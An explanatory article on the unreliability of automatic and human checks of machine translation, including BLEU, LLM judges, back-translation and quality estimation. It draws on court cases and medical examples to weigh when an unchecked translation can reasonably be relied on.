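Each method catches some of these errors, but none is dependable for all three kinds of input. Standard scores change very little when a word is translated in the wrong sense. Translating the output back into the source language reveals a changed number or a missing clause, but often fails to reveal a wrong sense. Readers and editors notice odd wording but tend to miss errors in smooth sentences. Rules written to catch a specific error work best, but someone has to know about the error first.

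### One wrong noun in an overlap score

Spanish *muñeca* means both wrist and doll. Suppose a system translates *Se rompió la muñeca al caerse de la bicicleta de camino al colegio*, and the reference translation is "She broke her wrist when she fell off her bicycle on the way to school". The table shows three possible outputs and their BLEU scores, calculated without the full stop. Each output is as long as the reference, so BLEU is the fourth root of the product of the four shares in the second column.

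| Output | Sequences of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words that match the reference | BLEU | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| She broke her **doll** when she fell off her bicycle on the way to school | 14/15, 12/14, 10/13, 8/12 | 80.0 | Wrong |
| She broke her wrist when she fell off her **bike** on the way to school | 14/15, 12/14, 10/13, 8/12 | 80.0 | Right |
| She **fractured** her wrist when she fell off her **bike** on the way to school | 13/15, 10/14, 8/13, 6/12 | 66.1 | Right |

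"Bike" lowers the score exactly as much as "doll", and the version with two good synonyms scores 14 points less than the one with "doll". In a longer text, the mistake barely affects the score. If 19 other sentences of the same length match their references perfectly, "doll" lowers the score for all 20 from 100 to 99.0. Real translations differ from their references in many harmless ways, so nobody would notice a one-point drop.

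Learned scores can be wrong in the same way. Zouhar and colleagues report ratings for translations of the sentence about a racehorse "travelling beautifully", which Google Translate took to mean that the horse was making a journey. People gave Google's translation 70 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 100. An automatic metric ranked Google's first, with 86.0, against 79.5 for Gemini's and 83.2 for GPT's.

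### Do standard tests reveal wrong senses?

Martelli and colleagues asked whether a developer who relies on the usual tests would notice that a system handles ambiguous words badly. They had systems translate two standard collections, Flores-200 (news, children's and travel articles) and Medline-2022 (biomedical abstracts). They scored the translations with BLEU, chrF++, COMET and BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the words in the output with those in the reference. They then compared how each score ranked the systems with how DiBiMT accuracy ranked them.

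On Flores-200 the rankings agreed well in seven of the eight languages (Kendall's τ between 0.56 and 1.00), but not in Chinese (0.11 to 0.24). The scores may be measuring overall translation quality rather than the handling of ambiguous words, since a system that is good at ambiguous words is probably good at most other things too. The size of the differences supports this, because DiBiMT accuracy rose by about 15 points from the smallest NLLB-200 model to the largest, while all four scores rose only modestly. Most of the scores also ranked M2M100 differently from DiBiMT, perhaps because that model translates reasonably well overall but is weak on ambiguous words.

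The experiment cannot show whether the scores penalise wrong senses too lightly or the two collections contain too few difficult words for the differences to appear. Either way, a good result on a standard test is poor evidence that a system handles rare senses.

Züfle and colleagues compared automatic scores for translations of disfluent speech with human ratings. People rated four systems' translations of the telephone utterances for meaning and for how well they kept the hesitant style, and the overall rating was the average of the two. The table shows how closely four automatic measures followed the overall rating. The first three were GPT-5.2 prompted to grade the translation with a reference, GPT-5.2 prompted to grade it without one, and chrF.

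| Measure | Agreement on single utterances (Kendall's τ) | Agreement on whole systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 as judge, with a reference | 0.47 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, no reference | 0.42 | 91 |
| chrF | 0.39 | 93 |
| COMET-Kiwi, no reference | 0.31 | 80 |

When the separate ratings for style and meaning are included, agreement on single utterances ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Ignoring ties, a measure with that level of agreement ranks two translations of an utterance in the same order as people do 63% to 73% of the time. Agreement on whole systems is higher, at 78% to 93%, because averaging over many utterances cancels out individual mistakes. It also rests on only four systems of very different designs, which are easy to tell apart. These measures can therefore help someone choose a system, but they are a weak guide to whether a particular sentence is right, which is what a pharmacist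 serving a customer needs to know.

### Rules that name the expected error

The contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark wrote rules for each example, such as that the Czech translation must not make the two nurses who share the men's record women. Zouhar and colleagues had Google's Gemma 4 first give each translation a general grade and then check it against the rules. Twenty-two people fluent in the languages concerned also rated a sample of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. The table covers the seven translators these people rated. It also includes a version of COMET that uses no reference translation.

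| Translator | Gemma 4's general grade | Passed the rules, checked by Gemma 4 (%) | COMET without a reference | People, without rules | People, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 78.3 | 99.1 | 60.4 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 43.7 | 64.6 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 83.1 | 14.8 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 80.0 | 18.3 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
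| Gemma 4 | 84.8 | 12.0 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77.2 | 6.7 | 67.0 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 61.8 | 2.9 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Without the rules, Gemma 4 graded its own translations highest of the seven and the human ones fifth. With the rules, it put the human translations far ahead. A model that defaults to female nurses when it translates will probably do the same when it grades. A prompt that tells it to check the gender makes grading much easier, because the model no longer has to work out which fault to look for.

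The rules also changed people's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed the human contributors by 4.4 points without the rules and by 22.7 with them. Even fluent readers had evidently overlooked faults or thought them minor. Zouhar and colleagues think the second explanation is at least partly right, since annotators and contributors may disagree about how much a fault matters.

COMET's ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the human ranking, with Google Translate first and the human translations last. One likely reason is that literal translations stay closest to the source but are often wrong on a benchmark full of slang, metaphors and unusual senses. Over the whole comparison, rankings based on the rules agreed with the human ranking at a τ of 0.91, compared with 0.35 for general grades from LLMs and 0.16 for automatic metrics.

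Checking rules also reduced models' favouritism towards their own translations. When Gemma 4 gave general grades, it ranked its own translations higher than other models ranked them, by 27.7% of the ranking's length. When it checked rules, the difference was 9.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, ranking its own translations lower than others did, by about 8% or 9% under either method.

The drawback is that the contributors wrote their rules after seeing what the systems got wrong, so no such rules exist for a new text. LLMs are not yet good at writing them. When models wrote their own rules before translating, their average pass rate was only 13.0%, far below their rate with the contributors' rules. To write a rule that *babka* means a pastry in a certain sentence, a model must already have identified that meaning and flagged the word as a possible source of error. A rule also covers only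 the fault it describes, so a translation can pass and still contain other mistakes.

### Automatic marking of errors

Quality estimation needs neither a reference translation nor a rule, so it can be used on any new text. In its simplest form, it gives a translation a single score. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested one such program, COMET-QE, on 28 sentences of hospital discharge instructions that Google Translate had put into Chinese. The study converted the scores into three labels and compared them with the judgements of three bilingual physicians. The physicians considered nine of the translations a moderate to life-threatening risk. COMET-QE gave only two of these nine the lowest label. It labelled five as keeping most of the source's meaning and two as consistent with the source.

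Newer systems mark the words they consider wrong, which is more useful than a score to someone who can read the translation. *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs* (Yeom, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which OpenAI's o3 puts numbered tags around each error and gives its type and severity. In one example, a German sentence about a man who arrived on Tuesday but forgot to bring the documents is translated as "He arrived on Monday but forgot the documents." A correct annotation tags "Monday" as a major mistranslation and marks the place where "to bring" is missing as a minor omission.

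On about 40,000 translations from English into six languages, o3 scored an F1 of 27.1 out of 100 for marking the same characters as human annotators when identifying errors. It found 32% of what the annotators marked (recall), and 27% of its own marks were correct (precision). The best specialised network, xCOMET-XXL, reached an F1 of 17.3 even with a reference translation. Scores for o3 ranged from 17.9 for Chinese to 32.2 for Japanese. The scoring program gave only half credit when o3 found the right place but misjudged the severity. It also ignored omissions, so the figures don't measure whether o3 notices dropped words.

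Prompting can shift the balance between false alarms and missed errors. When o3 was told to mark only errors it was confident about, its precision rose from 22% to 27% and its recall fell from 38% to 32%. A user who worries more about missed errors would want the opposite instruction.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* gives a better picture of how well a newer model finds errors, by comparing its marks with those of professional translators. For each of nine languages, one professional marked the errors in 25 test questions that DeepL had translated from English, 225 in all. A program's mark counted as correct if its overlap with a professional's mark covered at least 80% of the shorter mark.

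| Annotator | Errors found (recall, %) | F1 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 32 | 28 |
| Mistral-Large | 17 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 15 |
| LLaMA-4 | 8 | 13 |

GPT-5.2's recall of 44% and F1 of 55 imply a precision of roughly 73%. Most of the errors it marked were therefore ones the professional had also marked, but it missed more than half of the professional's total. Its F1 ranged from 34 to 78 between languages. These figures cannot be compared with those for o3, because the texts and the matching rules differ.

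Only one person marked each language, so part of the shortfall may be ordinary disagreement between annotators, and a second professional might not have matched the first much better than GPT-5.2 did. But the researchers also read some of the output and found that GPT-5.2 sometimes missed subtle differences of meaning, the kind that matter for ambiguous words and near-synonyms. In one French question, for instance, the moral judgement "wrong" was translated as *faux*, which means factually false.

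### When a back-translation hides the error

Translating a sentence back into English can hide a homonym error. If an Italian translation of "He poured a shot of whiskey" uses *sparo*, a gunshot, an Italian reader would find it absurd. But English also calls a gunshot a "shot", so the back-translation may well match the original word for word. A good translation can look worse, because one that uses *bicchierino* may come back as "He poured a small glass of whiskey", which might make a careful user suspicious.

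The table gives plausible back-translations for this sentence and others. They are illustrations, not test results.

| Source | Translation | Likely back-translation | What the user concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He poured a shot of whiskey | *sparo* (gunshot), wrong | He poured a shot of whiskey | All is well |
| He poured a shot of whiskey | *iniezione* (injection), wrong | He poured an injection of whiskey | Something is wrong |
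| He poured a shot of whiskey | *bicchierino* (little glass), right | He poured a small glass of whiskey | Perhaps something is wrong |
| The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow | *chiamerà* (will phone), wrong | The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow | All is well |
| He painted the bedroom wall | *Mauer* (outside wall), wrong | He painted the bedroom wall | All is well |
| Take two, no, three tablets | *Tome dos comprimidos* (take two), wrong | Take two tablets | Something is wrong |

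Back-translation can hide a wrong sense in two ways. In the simpler one, the source word covers both senses, so the wrong translation is translated back into the same word. This will happen often, because systems tend to choose a word's most common sense, and the source word is usually the natural English word for that sense. The check is therefore weakest on the errors that ambiguous words typically cause. It exposes *iniezione* only because English has a separate word, "injection", that fits it better than "shot".

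The second way is that the backward system corrects the mistake. When it translates *uno sparo di whisky*, the word *whisky* makes "a shot of whiskey" far more probable than "a gunshot of whiskey", even if the system would translate *sparo* on its own as "gunshot". The sensible English sentence then hides the mistake. Looking up *sparo* by itself in a dictionary avoids this, since the entry will give the meaning related to guns and not the one related to drinks.

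Near-synonyms are a more general problem for back-translation. English uses "wall" for both *Wand* and *Mauer*, so a back-translation into English normally can't show which word the German had. It also doesn't show register. When a language has a distinction that English lacks, the user sees it only if the backward system spells it out, for example by translating *gege* as "older brother".

Errors in self-corrections are easier to catch by back-translation, because numbers and days nearly always have a single counterpart in the other language. *Dos* comes back as "two", and a user who compares the two English sentences will see that "three" is missing. *Tome dos, no tres comprimidos* would come back as "Take two, not three tablets", which is plainly the wrong way round. But back-translation cannot catch errors made before the translation. If a speech recogniser has already turned a broken-off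 sentence into a complete one with a different meaning, a faithful translation and back-translation will both match the faulty transcript.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of multilingual manuals for farm machinery, reviews the earlier evidence, which fits this account. In one early test, a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" produced the original phrase when translated back. The same study found almost no correlation between the BLEU score of a translation and that of its round trip. When later researchers compared meaning instead of wording, round-trip scores correlated well with human ratings for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences.

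Developers also use round trips as an automatic test. *M-GATE* (2026) has LLMs translate 100 English items into another language and back, and 13 of those items depend on an ambiguous word. In one of them, "The composer scored the film in under three weeks", "scored" means "wrote the music for". As with "shot", a system that chose a word for scoring a goal could still get "scored" back and pass. *M-GATE* leaves out deliberately ambiguous sentences and English wordplay because a round trip forces the system to settle on one reading.

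Back-translation can still help find errors in a large body of text. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) translated 3,000 English translations of Pali scriptures back into Pali and compared the results with the originals by their shared characters. Reviewing the 20% that matched the originals least would have caught 139 of about 207 major errors (67%), compared with about 41 for a random 20%. Of the 600 translations a reviewer would have read, 23% had a major error. Another score, based on how unfamiliar the source passage was and how far the translation departed from other models' versions, caught 147 major errors, including 128 that back-translation also caught. The researchers deliberately weighted the sample toward high-risk passages, which makes errors easier to rank, so results on ordinary text would probably be weaker.

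### Readers who cannot read the translation

Mehandru and colleagues tested both kinds of help on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Each physician saw the 28 discharge sentences with their Chinese translations and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. Then 30 of the physicians saw the sentences again with COMET-QE's labels, and the other 35 saw them with back-translations by Google Translate. The researchers had favoured complex sentences and words with several meanings when choosing the 28 sentences.

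Quality estimation improved physicians' decisions overall more than back-translation did. The main measure added a physician's stated confidence for every right decision and subtracted it for every wrong one. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 in the group with quality-estimation labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 in the group with back-translations. However, the back-translation group was far better at rejecting harmful translations.

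| English sentence (some shortened) | Risk of the Chinese version | Right decision with back-translation (%) | Right decision with COMET-QE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee." | High | 91 | 37 |
| Instructions for taking doxycycline and Keflex | High | 94 | 53 |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and a "1 week of clonazepam bridge" | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| "Please try to drink fluids" to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
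| Advice to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31 | 23 |

These results are consistent with the whiskey example. In the epilepsy sentence, the ambiguous word "bridge" has a rare sense, a short course of a drug to cover a gap in treatment. A bilingual reader found that the Chinese version contained a "seizure of seizure" and a "Clonazepam-am-bridge". These garbled phrases probably alerted the physicians, since "bridge" alone could have come back unchanged.

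Part of the advantage may also come from caution. Back-translation adds its own errors, which can make a good translation look bad, and the physicians who saw back-translations were worse than the others at approving adequate translations. Rejecting every translation would catch every harmful error, but the 31% on the advice about painkillers shows that the physicians did not go that far. They trusted back-translation less than COMET-QE, rating their confidence in using it at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6, although COMET-QE let more of the harmful translations through.

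Back-translation can also reassure people without cause. *INVAR-Agri* describes an experiment in which 52 users had to write messages in a language they did not know. Back-translation raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. Mehandru and colleagues add that the task was booking a hotel room.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, showed 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish 20 sentences of Covid-19 guidance and asked whether the Spanish translation of each was safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the translations were good enough to share. Each participant decided first without help and then with one of four aids: coloured highlights from xCOMET-XXL on the Spanish text, a short written assessment by the LLM Llama 3, a back-translation, or a table of questions and answers. For the table, Llama 3 wrote questions about the English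 original and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.

| Help | Right decisions afterwards (%) | Changed from right to wrong (%) | Stayed wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights on the Spanish | 64.7 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| Written assessment by an LLM | 69.3 | 13.3 | 18.1 |
| Back-translation | 71.6 | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |

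Every kind of help except the highlights made a statistically significant difference, and back-translation raised accuracy by nearly a fifth. The highlights failed because they marked words the participants could not read. The LLM's assessments misled people most often, perhaps because a confident verdict is easier to follow than a comparison. The table worked best, though its lead over back-translation could be due to chance.

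With the table, a reader has to check one fact at a time. For the pharmacist's sentence, the question might be how many tablets to take, with the answer "three" from the original and "two" from the translation. But the second answer comes from a back-translation, so the table has the weakness described above. If the question were what the man poured, both answers would be "a shot of whiskey".

Even with help, participants were better at approving good translations than at rejecting bad ones. The bad ones were human translations that a program had deliberately altered, and the researchers chose sentences on which bilingual judges largely agreed. Subtler errors would presumably be harder to catch. The experiment also did not cover people who receive a translation and cannot read the original. Ki and colleagues point out that a back-translation is no use to them. The pharmacy customer given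 *Tome dos comprimidos* sees only the Spanish, which is faultless in itself. *INVAR-Agri* mentions a pilot study in which users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsy ones.

### Editors who can compare both texts

Someone who reads both languages can look for errors directly, as professional editors of machine translation do. *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) reports on 20 Spanish-speaking translation students. Each had ChatGPT-4.5 translate a 127-word German news report on inflation, then corrected the Spanish in a 45-minute class, using dictionaries but no other translation system. The researchers compared the German text, ChatGPT's translation and the student's corrected version, and recorded what happened to each disputed passage.

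| What the student did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Corrected an error by ChatGPT | 37 |
| Left an error by ChatGPT in place | 23 |
| Replaced an error by ChatGPT with a different error | 7 |
| Replaced a correct wording with an incorrect one | 28 |
| Replaced a correct wording with another correct one | 37 |

The students repaired 37 of ChatGPT's 67 errors, or 55%. They corrected ten errors of terminology and left seven, but corrected only three errors of tense and left nine. They corrected two distortions of meaning and left three. Mihalache and Varela Salinas conclude that students tend to trust fluent sentences, even ones that contain subtle distortions. An error of tense or meaning leaves the Spanish grammatical, so an editor finds it only by going back to the German.

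The study did not measure trust, however. It had no recordings of the students at work and no interviews, so an uncorrected error could equally mean that a student had not understood the German. Most of the students were at about lower-intermediate level in the language. It is also unclear what eight of the students did, because their records show no errors, corrections or rewordings, although they started from nearly the same translation as the other twelve. Experienced translators would probably do better, but the study did not include any.

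The students treated near-synonyms as improvements, changing one correct wording to another 37 times. Most of these changes concerned terminology (16) or style (12), and they took time without making the text better. The same habit introduced errors in 28 places, where a student replaced a correct word or form with a wrong one. As a result, editing reduced the number of errors only from 67 to 58.

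## When is it reasonable to rely on an automatic translation?

People who cannot check a translation can reasonably act on it if a mistake would do little harm or would be noticed before it did any. Acting on it is rarely reasonable when one wrong word could change what a patient takes or what a person agrees to. Several American courts have had to decide the legal consequences of such errors.

### A verb in a traffic stop

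On 21 September 2017, Kansas trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving a car with a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Wolting learned that the car belonged to Cruz-Zamora's girlfriend and contained $7,700 in cash. By his own account, he then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his eyes and then at the car. According to Wolting, Cruz-Zamora said "yeah, yeah go". Wolting searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

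Google Translate turned "Can I search the car?" into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* usually means to look for something, so the Spanish question is roughly "Can I look for the car?", which makes little sense when the car is a few steps away. Google Translate translated the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car". Many wrong senses don't show up in a back-translation, but this one would have warned Wolting.

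American police may search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the prosecution must prove that the consent was clear and voluntary. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), federal judge Carlos Murguia ruled that the prosecution had not proved this and excluded the drugs from evidence.

The verb was only part of the judge's reasoning. By one interpreter's count, Cruz-Zamora said nine times during the stop that he did not understand. Just before the "yeah" that seemed to give consent, he had asked *¿Cómo?* The transcript translates this as "How?", but the same interpreter pointed out that it can also mean "What do you mean?" Nobody had kept a record of what Wolting typed, so the court could not tell which question the "yeah" answered.

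The prosecution argued that Wolting had relied on Google in good faith, and that someone who didn't speak Spanish could not judge a live interpreter's accuracy either. Murguia replied that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when better options existed. The two uses involve the same tool and languages, and differ only in how serious a mistake would be.

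A neural system like Google Translate uses the other words in a sentence as context, so two professional interpreters overstated its weakness when they testified that it cannot take context into account. But a five-word question typed on its own gave it very little context.

Other courts have reached different results with similar words. Grosdidier's *Using Google Translate to Obtain Search Consents* describes a Texas case, *United States v. Salas Antuna*, in which a trooper first asked in English whether he could look, pointing to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver opened it. The trooper used Google Translate to ask *¿Puedo buscar?* only after that search. The court accepted that the Spanish was legally imprecise but found the trooper's reliance on it reasonable. The shorter question may also have been better, because "Can I look?" makes sense with a gesture towards the trunk, whereas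 *buscar el auto* means looking for the car.

In the case of a driver named Ramirez-Mendoza, Google Translate apparently used *registrar* for "to search", but the judge was not convinced that the word had this meaning because the prosecution had offered no evidence that it did. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* quotes the ruling, which contrasts the case with others that had accepted *buscar*. In one of those, *United States v. Leiva*, Judge Mills described the dispute as "a question of linguistic interpretation and context". *Registrar* is a standard Spanish verb for searching a place or a person, although it also means to register or record, so even a correct translation can fail in court if nobody can show that it is correct.

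### Translated documents as evidence

A written document leaves more time for checking. In October 2026 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals in the United Kingdom, considered a letter from a witness who said he had been politically active in Egypt with the man seeking asylum. According to the judge's account, quoted by Lee (2026) in *AA v SOSHD*, the English letter ended with an offer to adapt it to a formal affidavit or make the wording more neutral, as a chatbot would offer its user. The witness first said his daughter had translated the letter. When the judge asked about artificial intelligence, he said he had written it in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

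The judge thought it unfortunate that he had noticed the sentence and the solicitors who filed the letter had not. Having someone who reads both languages compare the texts is a good check in principle. But the daughter left in a sentence with no counterpart in the Arabic, which should have been the easiest kind of error to spot, so she may not have read to the end or compared the rest closely. The decision does not establish that ChatGPT and a relative's check are enough, because the opposing representative did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because of the AI translation.

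In a contract dispute that Mealey's reported in *Magistrate Judge* (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected a translated text message because the translator had used AI to help and had also sent the message himself. Because the judge relied on both facts, the ruling is weak evidence that AI assistance alone would have made the translation inadmissible. An independent translator might have been able to vouch for the same translation.

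### What courts and officials require

In the civil courts of England and Wales, whoever translates a foreign-language witness statement must sign it and certify that the translation is accurate. The Civil Justice Council (2026), an official advisory body, asked in its consultation *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* whether to also allow publicly available machine translation, provided that the party names the tool and the other side can run the original through it. The Council did not want to discourage people who have no lawyer and cannot afford a translator.

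Running the same tool again is a weak check because it may well repeat a wrong meaning of a word. A different system or a person who reads both languages is more likely to catch the mistake.

The Civil Justice Council also considers automatic transcription generally unobjectionable, and notes that no general rule requires lawyers to check the transcript. But speech recognition software sometimes changes what a speaker said. A translator could then truthfully certify an accurate translation of a faulty transcript, leaving the court with a statement the witness never made.

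The Civil Justice Council's final report, published in October 2026, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). The Council decided against making lawyers name the tools they use (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, 2026). Neither article mentions translation. A translation that picks the wrong sense of a word can change the substance of what a witness said, so it is unclear how the declaration would apply to someone whose English statement is a machine translation. The proposals will not be binding until they become court rules.

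The Home Office minister Mike Tapp (2026) confirmed in *Visas* that applicants for United Kingdom visas must supply the original document and a full translation that the decision maker can independently verify. The law firm Clarkslegal argues in *AI vs Home Office approved translations* that the immigration rules do not properly address AI. It says the distinction between human and machine translation becomes artificial if a translator merely reviews and signs a machine's output.

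Some courts publish machine translations, but only as an aid to reading. According to a notice on network-presidents.eu (2026), the website of a network of presidents of European supreme courts, its automatic translations of judgments have no legal effect, and the original prevails if the two differ. Under that policy, a foreign lawyer can use a translation to find a relevant judgment but has to check the original before relying on a particular phrase.

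### Health information in Igbo

In medicine, the person who acts on a translation often never sees the original. Mehandru and colleagues found dangerous errors in translated discharge instructions, but they had favoured difficult sentences. For *Quantifying the Contribution of MWEs and Polysemy in Translation Errors*, Ohuoba, Sharoff and Walker (2024) used Google Translate to translate five ordinary health texts, mostly about Covid-19, into Igbo, a Nigerian language with about 45 million speakers. The texts came from American, British, Nigerian and international health bodies and contained 168 sentences, which the researchers divided into 216 segments. They also translated the sentences themselves for comparison and graded each error by severity.

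| Severity | Definition | English text | Meaning of the Igbo | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong, but the reader can work out the meaning | Have a high temperature | Have a high hotness | 42 |
| Major | Hinders understanding or could do harm that is not life-threatening | If you book for someone | If you are writing about someone | 74 |
| Critical | Incomprehensible, dangerous or the opposite of the original | A positive test result for Covid-19 | A negative test result for Covid-19 | 51 |

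The translations had roughly one critical error for every four segments. Texts for the public, written in easier English, still had 52 major or critical errors per 100 segments, compared with 80 in texts for health professionals. None of the 20 numbers in the texts caused a major or critical error. That is a small sample, but it suggests that a wrong dose is more likely to come from a speaker's correction or from the words around a number than from the number itself.

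Ohuoba and colleagues report that the most common causes of critical errors are ambiguous words and multi-word expressions, which are phrases whose meaning does not follow from their separate words, such as "run a temperature". Their counts are consistent with this, since grammar caused no major or critical errors, medical terminology caused 40, and 85 fell into a general category.

The boundary between the categories is loose, though. "Positive test result" is classed as a terminology error, but the problem is that "positive" has two senses. To a doctor, a positive result means that the test found the disease, while in everyday use "positive" means good. The Igbo translation, *dị mma*, means "good", so a patient would naturally think the test had not found the disease. Ambiguous words may therefore cause some of the terminology errors as well.

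These results describe one system before mid-2024 and one language with little training text. When Ohuoba and colleagues wrote, the Igbo Wikipedia had about 18,000 articles and the English one had 6.7 million. They also cite an earlier test of 20 short, unambiguous phrases in 107 languages, in which Google Translate was almost perfect for the languages with the most training text but accurate only 47.5% of the time for Igbo. Its fluency in one language therefore doesn't show how accurate it will be in another.

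Under a 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services, hospitals and other providers that receive federal money must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The discharge instruction about a "clonazepam bridge" meets at least the last two conditions.

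### Weighing a mistake against the alternative

These judgements depend on the same few quantities, which a rough inequality can bring together. Relying on an unchecked translation makes sense when

p × u × L < C

where p is the probability of a harmful error, u the probability that nobody notices it in time, L the loss it would cause, and C the extra cost of a professional translator or interpreter. Suppose that p is 1%, u is 50% and a mistake would cost £20,000. The expected loss is £100, so an interpreter who charges £60 is worth hiring. If the mistake would cost only £200, the expected loss is £1 and the machine is good enough.

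Professional translators also make mistakes, so p should strictly be the difference between the machine's error rate and the professional's. If no professional is available, C becomes the harm of not communicating. In an epidemic or an emergency, that harm can be large enough to justify using a translation that would otherwise be unacceptable.

Nobody can measure p for a single sentence, but the evidence shows what raises or lowers it, and what affects u and L.

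| Condition | Lower risk | Higher risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | A driver's destination | Consent, a dose, a diagnosis | The distinction in *Cruz-Zamora* |
| Sense of the word | Its usual meaning | A rare or specialist meaning | DiBiMT accuracy was 34.5 points lower for the rarest senses |
| Context | A whole document on a known subject | One short sentence | LLMs chose words well when they had the preceding sentence |
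| Language pair | Both languages have plenty of training text | One has very little | Google Translate's results in Igbo |
| Input | Text that the writer has reread | A transcript of spontaneous speech | Withdrawn words lowered translation scores |
| Checking | Someone compares both texts | Only the recipient reads the translation | Editors and physicians still missed many errors |

These conditions are only a guide. For example, systems did worse on DiBiMT in Dutch than in several languages with less training text. Wolting's question was typed and involved a language pair with plenty of training text. But it was short, it used its verb in the less likely sense, nobody could check the Spanish, and the answer affected a constitutional right.

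The risk of a mistranslation also grows with the length of the text. If a system translates 99 of every 100 ambiguous words correctly and its errors are independent, a text with 100 such words has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong sense (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). That risk is acceptable for a reader who wants the gist of a report, but not for someone who intends to sign a contract, because the wrong word may be in an important clause.

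### Rewriting the text before translating it

The writer of the original knows what the words are meant to mean, which is an advantage over everyone who checks the translation. The writer can replace an ambiguous word in a few seconds, and this works even with programs that accept no instructions. The table shows such replacements for sentences discussed so far, but nobody has tested them.

| Original | Risk | Clearer version |
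|---|---|---|
| Can I search the car? | "Look for the car" | May I look inside your car? You can say no. |
| Even if you've had a positive test result | "Negative" or "good" result | Even if a test has already found that you had Covid-19 |
| If you book for someone | "Write about someone" | If you make an appointment for another person |
| 1 week of clonazepam bridge | A meaningless phrase | Take clonazepam for one week, to cover the gap in your treatment |
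| He bought a bass | Fish or instrument | He bought a bass guitar |
| Take two, no, three tablets | Either number may survive | Take three tablets |

The best evidence for rewriting a difficult sentence before translating it is indirect. On the Last Translation Benchmark, LLMs did far better when the prompt included rules that explained the difficulty. The original sentence stayed the same in those tests, but a rewritten sentence supplies much the same information as the rules.

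The hard part is noticing which words need checking. Professionals can easily overlook words with a technical meaning and a different everyday one, such as "positive" and "bridge", because the technical meaning comes to mind first. Very common short words are also worth checking. Ohuoba and colleagues report that English "back" has 36 senses and at least six Igbo translations.

A rewritten sentence needs checking from the beginning, because changing one word can alter the translation of others.

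The advice to rewrite does not apply to testimony, because a witness statement is meant to preserve the witness's own words. The Civil Justice Council has proposed a declaration that AI has not rephrased them. It is safer to add a note telling the translator the intended sense than to change the text.

If the text can't be rewritten, the user can give an LLM a sentence of context, such as "A police officer is asking a driver for permission to search the inside of his car." Naming only the subject field helped only slightly in Man and colleagues' experiment, so it is better to give the meaning of the difficult word as well.

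The remedy for a self-correction is to translate only the final version. A pharmacist speaking into a translation app can stop, delete the recording and say "Take three tablets". Someone working from a transcript can remove the withdrawn number, unless the reader needs to know that the speaker changed it. It is safest for the speaker to correct the transcript, since anyone else may mistake an intended word for a slip.

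Saving the original and the translation together also helps. Wolting's questions were the best evidence of what Cruz-Zamora had agreed to, but they disappeared from the screen.

### Having the system ask

When a sentence lacks information a translator needs, such as whether "his brother" is older or younger, a translation system could ask for it, as a human interpreter would.

The closest experiment concerns speech recognition. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a program that runs alongside a recogniser and looks for stretches of speech that the recogniser would probably transcribe better from a cleaner recording. The program quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. An LLM uses the answer to correct only that stretch. On recordings of meetings and dinner parties, this cut the word error rate by up to 24% in relative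 terms.

To decide when to ask the speaker a question, the program assigns a penalty to each interruption and to each word the speaker must repeat, then compares the total with the number of errors that a repetition would probably correct. This is the same trade-off as in the inequality above, applied to a few words at a time.

Detecting the doubtful words is the difficult part. When the researchers set the program so that 70% of the tokens it flagged were wrong, it found between 10% and 49% of the wrong tokens, depending on the recordings. Parashar and colleagues note that words that sound alike can still be confused after the speaker repeats them clearly, so asking for a repetition cannot settle every doubt.

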